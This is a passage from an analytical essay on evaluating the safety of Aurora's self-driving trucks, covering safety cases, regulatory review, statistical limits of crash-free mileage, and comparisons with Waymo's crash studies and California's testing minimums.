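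The reconstructions probably also involved some guesswork, because crash records seldom describe every vehicle's movements from second to second. Aurora's *Preventing Fatal Collisions* (2024), which describes a similar study of 14 fatal crashes on Interstate 5 in California, acknowledges that the simulations varied details from police reports and may differ from the original crashes. Aurora tested its software, the Aurora Driver, both as the vehicle that initiated a crash and as a vehicle that had to react. It concluded that the Aurora Driver would not have caused any of the fatal collisions, which is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them.

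*Driverless, not ruleless* (Interiano, 2026), a later article on Aurora's website, says that self-driving trucks would have avoided the crash in all 29 cases in the Texas study. It omits the study's qualification that the software took only the initiating vehicle's place.

The larger problem is that past crashes reflect the mistakes of human drivers. Software could avoid all of those mistakes and still make new ones, such as braking hard on a clear motorway because it has misread a shadow. NHTSA's crash types have the same gap because they also come from human driving. In the formula, both sources help to fill in rows for human errors, but the software's own errors need rows as well.

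### From test results to a safety case

Urmson's answer to the limits of any single test is the safety case. In his 2023 testimony he contrasted it with "simply reporting on miles driven or disengagements", which need not show that a vehicle is safe in any particular setting. The argument starts from one claim, that Aurora's self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Aurora divides this into five principles, and Beuse's 2024 slides count 460 claims beneath them:

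| Principle | What Aurora has to show | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Proficient | The vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation | 239 |
| Fail-safe | It is acceptably safe when something breaks | 45 |
| Continuously improving | The company evaluates and resolves safety problems | 57 |
| Resilient | The vehicle is acceptably safe despite foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events | 79 |
| Trustworthy | The company itself deserves trust | 40 |

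Staff choose the claims that fit each use. *The lifecycle of a Safety Case at Aurora* (Aurora, 2022) reports about 200 claims for trucks with a safety driver and almost 500 for trucks without one. The driverless case omits claims about hiring and training safety drivers and adds claims about stopping safely after a fault.

*Assurance Through Safety Cases* (Beuse and Lieu, 2023) traces one claim to its evidence. Subclaim G5.1.1.1.3, under "trustworthy", is that Aurora continually reviews the industry's standards and documents how it follows them. The evidence might include a procedure for finding new standards and a library of existing ones, with records of how Aurora conforms to each. Beuse and Lieu would also expect evidence under "proficient" that engineers had turned the standards into requirements for the vehicle.

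That claim can be true even of a company whose trucks drive badly. Claims about driving need results from simulations, tracks and roads, and for these claims a safety case improves on a simple total of miles. Beuse and Lieu write that evidence without a claim is "simply trivia". Five billion equivalent miles are weak evidence by themselves, but the cut-in tests among them could be good evidence for a claim about cut-ins.

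Aurora closes a claim when the system passes the tests for the related requirement. If the system fails, staff may fix the problem or reduce the risk, or the company's Safety Review Board may accept the risk as it stands. A closed safety case can therefore include failures whose risks executives have accepted.

Aurora's Autonomy Readiness Measure gave outsiders a single figure for progress towards closing the Dallas–Houston safety case. It stood at 93% in mid-January 2024, 15 months before the driverless launch. Such a percentage is a poor guide to the remaining danger, because the unfinished claims may be the hardest or the most important.

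### Who judges the case

One objection to the safety case is that Aurora writes the claims, gathers the evidence and decides whether it is good enough. The Safety Review Board, which approves or rejects each case, consists of Aurora's senior leaders. Urmson, as chief executive, is ultimately accountable for safety, and the release process also considers business and legal risks. Executives under pressure to launch have a reason to find the evidence sufficient.

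The company has at least been willing to launch late. In 2021 Urmson expected to deliver the trucking product in 2023. In 2023 he planned to start driverless runs in 2024, but they began in 2025. The delays may have had causes other than safety, but they count against the idea that the board approved whatever was needed to meet the schedule.

Self-assessment is more convincing when someone has tried hard to prove it wrong. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the British safety consultancy Adelard, recommend looking for "defeaters", or reasons a claim might not hold. Some are evidence that the claim is false, such as a truck failing to stop for a person in its lane. Others weaken the support for it, such as finding that the simulated person was easier to detect than a real one. Bloomfield and colleagues list personal bias and insufficient test coverage among the sources of doubt,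 and suggest building a counter-case to try to refute the claim. The best people to build it would be outsiders who could choose tests the developers had never seen.

Aurora has had some outside scrutiny, but the audit described in its 2025 report did not cover the safety case itself. In June 2024 the company commissioned TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification firm, to examine its safety management system, the procedures staff use to report and deal with risks. Over two months the auditors reviewed documents and interviewed Urmson and other employees. They concluded that Aurora went beyond the guidance of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry body in which Aurora takes an active role. The audit is reasonable evidence that the organisation is orderly, but it did not establish that the trucks drive safely. Aurora also consults an outside advisory board every month, though the internal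 board makes the decision to launch.

Under California's 2026 rules, the DMV will evaluate the substance of a company's safety case when the company applies for a permit, and may use outside technical help, according to the law firm Covington. The federal regulator, NHTSA, only encourages companies to publish safety self-assessments, such as Aurora's 2025 report, and does not approve or comment on them.

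It is uncertain how closely the state will review a company's safety case. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a "comprehensive description" of the case and its evidence. The description "may include" how the company's tests cover unknown unsafe scenarios, which is weak wording for what could be the largest part of the risk. The department must also be satisfied that a vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk" before commercial deployment, but Covington notes that the rules do not define the term. The review will be much more useful if the department's experts examine the underlying test results, not just the summary.

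Aurora had earlier opposed compulsory safety cases. Beuse and Lieu argued in 2023 that a mandate could turn an "introspective activity" into a box-ticking exercise, and that companies should share their cases openly instead. The risk is real, but voluntary sharing has not given outsiders enough information to judge the cases. Aurora published only the top four levels of its framework, which set out what it intended to prove without the evidence.

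In January 2026 Aurora called for federal standards. Interiano's article backed two bills in Congress, the AMERICA DRIVES Act and a new draft of the SELF-DRIVE Act, and said they addressed safety cases. It did not say that a regulator would have to approve those cases. Urmson had asked Congress in 2023 to confirm federal authority over vehicle design and performance, but he also favoured self-certification, so the kind of national standard Aurora wants might still leave the final judgement on safety to the company.

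Holland & Knight (2026) reported that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress in July 2026 for a voluntary pilot programme with the power to override state laws. If Congress agrees, companies that join may be able to avoid California's review.

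## Road miles and crash rates compared with human drivers

Urmson has been less critical of road miles than of disengagements. In September 2018 he called distance driven "probably the most useful metric", because vehicles on real roads encounter situations that nobody anticipated. He added that miles on uncongested freeways are easy to accumulate, but engineers learn less from them than from miles in a busy city. In January 2020 he called it a "persistent misconception" that the team with the most on-road development miles would win.

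By late 2025 Aurora was advertising its own mileage totals. Its *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025), signed by Urmson, announced 100,000 driverless miles and a "perfect driverless safety record with zero Aurora Driver-attributed collisions". The total passed 250,000 in January 2026, according to the *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026), and 370,000 in April, according to the *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026). By the end of June it was nearly 440,000, still with no collisions attributed to the Aurora Driver.

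These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the 2020 remark was about development miles, which a company drives to find out what its software can't handle. Hard miles are more useful for that than easy ones. Driverless miles show whether the system crashes when no safety driver is there to prevent it, so they should resemble the trucks' everyday work, however dull. Urmson rated freeway miles low in 2018, but they are the right kind for judging a truck that will drive mostly on interstates.

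The letters are harder to reconcile with his warning to Congress about bare mileage totals. They give a mileage and a collision count but no comparable figure for human drivers, so a shareholder can't tell whether the record is impressive.

### What 440,000 miles can rule out

Suppose that a truck crashes at a constant average rate of *r* per mile, and that one crash doesn't make another more likely. The chance of no crashes in *n* miles is then e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. So after *n* miles without a crash:

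95% upper limit on the crash rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 440,000 miles, the limit is 6.8 crashes per million miles. At any higher rate, a truck would have less than a 5% chance of driving that far without a crash. The true rate could be far lower than this limit.

For the human rate, Urmson told Congress in 2023 that the United States has about 500,000 truck crashes a year. His testimony put the distance that trucks drive at 195 billion miles in the text and 300 billion in a footnote. The smaller figure probably covers only tractor-trailers, while the crash count appears to cover all large trucks, so the larger figure is the better match. The Federal Highway Administration's total for large trucks in 2021 was about 327 billion miles.

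| Truck miles a year | Crashes per million miles | Chance that an average human record shows no crash in 440,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 195 billion | 2.6 | 32% |
| 300 billion | 1.7 | 48% |
| 327 billion | 1.5 | 51% |

With either of the better mileage figures, about half of all human records of this length would also have no crashes. At the 100,000 miles that Aurora called perfect, about 85% would. The longer record is evidence that Aurora's trucks don't crash more than about four times as often as the average truck. It doesn't show whether they are safer than average or somewhat less safe, because even a truck with twice the average crash rate would have a 23% chance of driving 440,000 miles without a crash.

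Against an average of 1.7 crashes per million miles, Aurora would need about 1.8 million miles without a crash to show with 95% confidence that its trucks crash less often than average. Trucks that crashed half as often as average would have only a 22% chance of driving that far without a crash, so a realistic test needs more miles and has to allow for a few crashes.

### Attributed collisions and easy miles

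Even these modest conclusions are generous to Aurora, because it counts only collisions attributed to the Aurora Driver, while the 500,000 crashes include those that other people caused. If truck drivers caused half of them, the comparable human rate would be about 0.8 per million miles, and an average driver would have roughly a 70% chance of matching Aurora's record. In its shareholder letters, Aurora doesn't give the total number of collisions involving driverless trucks or explain how it decides which to attribute to its system. NHTSA ordered companies in 2021 to report crashes involving self-driving vehicles regardless of fault, so a count from those reports would be fairer to compare with the human total.

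Aurora's trucks also had easier conditions than the average truck driver. They did not start driving at night without a safety driver until the summer of 2025, and Aurora told shareholders that bad weather constrained its driverless operations in Texas about 40% of the time that year. Software released in January 2026 allowed the trucks to drive in rain, fog and heavy wind. When the trucks stay off the road in storms, their crash rate should be compared with that of human drivers in good weather. The comparison should also be limited to interstates, where crashes are generally less frequent per mile than on ordinary streets.

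By the end of April 2026, Aurora's trucks had driven more than 5.3 million commercial miles, of which only about 7% were driverless. Aurora can't use the rest to tighten the limit, because safety drivers were there to prevent crashes. The driverless total grew slowly in the spring, by less than 70,000 miles between the April announcement and the end of June. Aurora had cut its driverless fleet from the ten trucks it had in December to free capacity for testing new routes and preparing the next generation of trucks. Those trucks launched in July, so they drove none of the 440,000 driverless miles.

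### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

The classic calculation for deaths is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They started from a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to match various standards of proof:

- To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than the human one, the cars would need 275 million miles without a single death. This is the same 3 ÷ n rule, turned round.
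- To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, they would need 8.8 billion miles. An estimate that precise takes about 96 deaths, and at the human rate 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles.
- To show that they are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, they would need about 11 billion miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, the distance they would have to drive without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. They would take 400 years to cover the 8.8 billion miles needed to estimate their fatality rate to within 20%. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't prove safety before launch by test driving alone, which is close to Urmson's view.

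Billions of miles are needed to detect a small difference from the human death rate or to estimate a vehicle's death rate precisely. It takes fewer miles to show that a much safer vehicle is safer. A vehicle with a fifth of the human death rate would have a 55% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

The death rate with human drivers is higher for trucks. Urmson put the deaths in large-truck crashes at about 5,800 in 2021, which over 327 billion miles is one per 56 million miles. NHTSA counted about 5,500 in 2023, which changes the rate only a little. Aurora's 440,000 miles without a death are compatible with a death rate nearly 400 times the average for trucks. Nobody thinks Aurora's trucks are that dangerous, but the evidence that they are safer doesn't come from these miles.

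Aurora would need about 170 million driverless miles without a death to bring the limit down to the human average. Each of its trucks for the haulier Werner was averaging over 4,000 miles a week in spring 2026, or about 225,000 miles a year. Aurora planned to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026, which at that pace would take almost four years to drive 170 million miles. Aurora would probably have replaced the software many times by then, so the miles would come from a series of systems.

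### Finding a fair human benchmark

In 2018 Urmson raised a different objection to crash statistics. He wrote that most crashes by human drivers go unreported, so there is no reliable baseline for comparison with the crashes of self-driving vehicles.

Urmson was right that many minor crashes go unreported, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. NHTSA has estimated that police reports miss about 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone. If police reports also missed 60% of truck crashes, the true human rate would be about 4.2 per million miles instead of 1.7, and an average driver would have a 16% chance of covering 440,000 miles without a crash. This correction would help Aurora's case only if the company counted every minor crash its own trucks had. Truck crashes may also be reported more reliably than car crashes, because they tend to do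 more damage.

The objection is much weaker for severe crashes, because deaths are almost always recorded, while minor damage such as a scraped bumper often isn't. Researchers can therefore compare the types of crash that people report reliably and use surveys to correct the counts of the others. However, the human data are most reliable for severe crashes, which are rare, so self-driving fleets have had the fewest of them to compare.

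Waymo's researchers have built benchmarks along these lines for its robotaxis. They restrict the human data to passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where Waymo operates, and adjust for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. They also count the vehicles involved in crashes, not the crashes themselves. When two human drivers collide, both cars have contributed miles, so counting the collision once would make the human rate too low. The researchers raise the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. They do not need to decide who was at fault, because the human and Waymo figures both include crashes that somebody else caused.

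### What Waymo's record shows

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) applied these methods in *Traffic Injury Prevention* to 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver up to January 2025. Compared with the human benchmark, the cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or death, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections.

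The first of these results is based on only about two crashes, where the benchmark implied 13. Its 95% confidence interval is a reduction of 39% to 99%. The study is therefore good evidence that the cars had fewer serious crashes than people did, but it gives only a rough idea of how many fewer. By September 2025, Waymo's public figures covered 127 million miles and showed about 90% fewer serious crashes and about 80% fewer crashes with any injury. The two sets of figures agree, which is reassuring, though the later set includes the earlier miles.

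An obvious criticism is that Waymo employees wrote the study and chose the benchmark. Outsiders can check much of the study because Waymo publishes its crash data and the human crash records are public, but they rely on the company for the mileage. The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars. It is a fair test of whether robotaxis improve on the traffic they join, but too easy a test of whether they drive better than a sober person in a new car.

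Insurance claims provide a partial answer. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), at Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re, examined liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo had two bodily injury claims, while human drivers would have had about 26 over the same distance. Waymo still had about 90% fewer such claims when compared with human drivers in recent car models with modern safety equipment. Liability claims depend on who was responsible, so this method, unlike the comparison in Aurora's letters, counts only crashes attributed to the driver on both sides. The study is not fully independent either, because Swiss Re worked with Waymo on it.

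This evidence doesn't establish whether self-driving vehicles reduce deaths. At Urmson's figure of one death per 85 million miles, average human driving would lead to about 1.5 deaths in 127 million miles, with a 22% chance of none. The national figure is also a poor benchmark for city streets because it includes rural roads and freeways. The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, because many serious and fatal crashes have the same causes. But this inference relies on the event pyramid, and the ratio of injuries to deaths may be different for software than for human drivers. Koopman has long argued that robotaxis have driven too few miles for anyone to be sure that they save lives.

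### From city cars to highway trucks

Waymo's results are good evidence that self-driving vehicles can be safer than human drivers, but they provide little evidence about whether Aurora's trucks are. The two companies use different software and sensors. The Waymo study found the largest reduction in crashes at intersections, which interstates don't have, and its benchmark excludes freeways.

The consequences of an error differ too. A 70,000-pound truck at 70 miles an hour has about 75 times the kinetic energy of a 5,000-pound car at 30. It also needs far more room to stop, so its system has to recognise a stalled vehicle or a person in the lane from much farther away. A robotaxi that cannot identify an object can often slow down or stop with little danger, but a truck that stops in a freeway lane creates a new hazard.

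Aurora's newest long-range laser sensor has a range of one kilometre. Urmson told investors that this gives the truck more than 34 seconds to react at highway speed, "setting a new superhuman standard for safety". No human driver can reliably make out an obstacle that far ahead. But a truck can detect an object in good time and still misidentify it or wrongly predict its movement. Only tests of the whole system and its crash record can show whether the longer range prevents crashes.

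### California's mileage minimums

The rules that ended disengagement reports in California also set minimum distances for testing heavy trucks. A company must complete 500,000 test miles with a safety driver and 500,000 without one, including at least 100,000 of each in the state.

If a truck covered its 500,000 driverless miles without a crash, the upper limit on its crash rate would be 6 per million miles, more than three times the human average. An average human driver would have a 43% chance of driving that far without a crash. The 100,000 miles in California are much weaker evidence about California's roads in particular, because driving them without a crash gives an upper limit of 30 per million. The state can learn almost nothing about the rate of deaths from 500,000 miles.

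The minimums are better for detecting very bad systems. A truck that crashed ten times as often as average would be expected to have about eight crashes in 500,000 miles, with only about a 0.02% chance of having none. The miles with a safety driver can't be used this way, but they let engineers encounter local conditions before anyone removes the driver. They also produce hard-braking reports, which should be common enough to reveal some problems long before crashes do.

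A large fleet could reach these totals quickly. At 4,000 miles a week each, 200 trucks would cover 500,000 miles in less than five days, and 25 trucks would cover the 100,000 California miles in a week. All of those miles could be driven in one season on the same few roads. The department would learn more from a minimum that also specified the range of weather, traffic and routes than from a higher total.

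Aurora has only begun this process. Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, reported in August that Aurora and its rival Kodiak had received California's first permits to test self-driving trucks. The permits came days after the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, sued to have the rules repealed. If the union wins, the companies could lose their legal path to operating in California, no matter how many miles their trucks have driven elsewhere.
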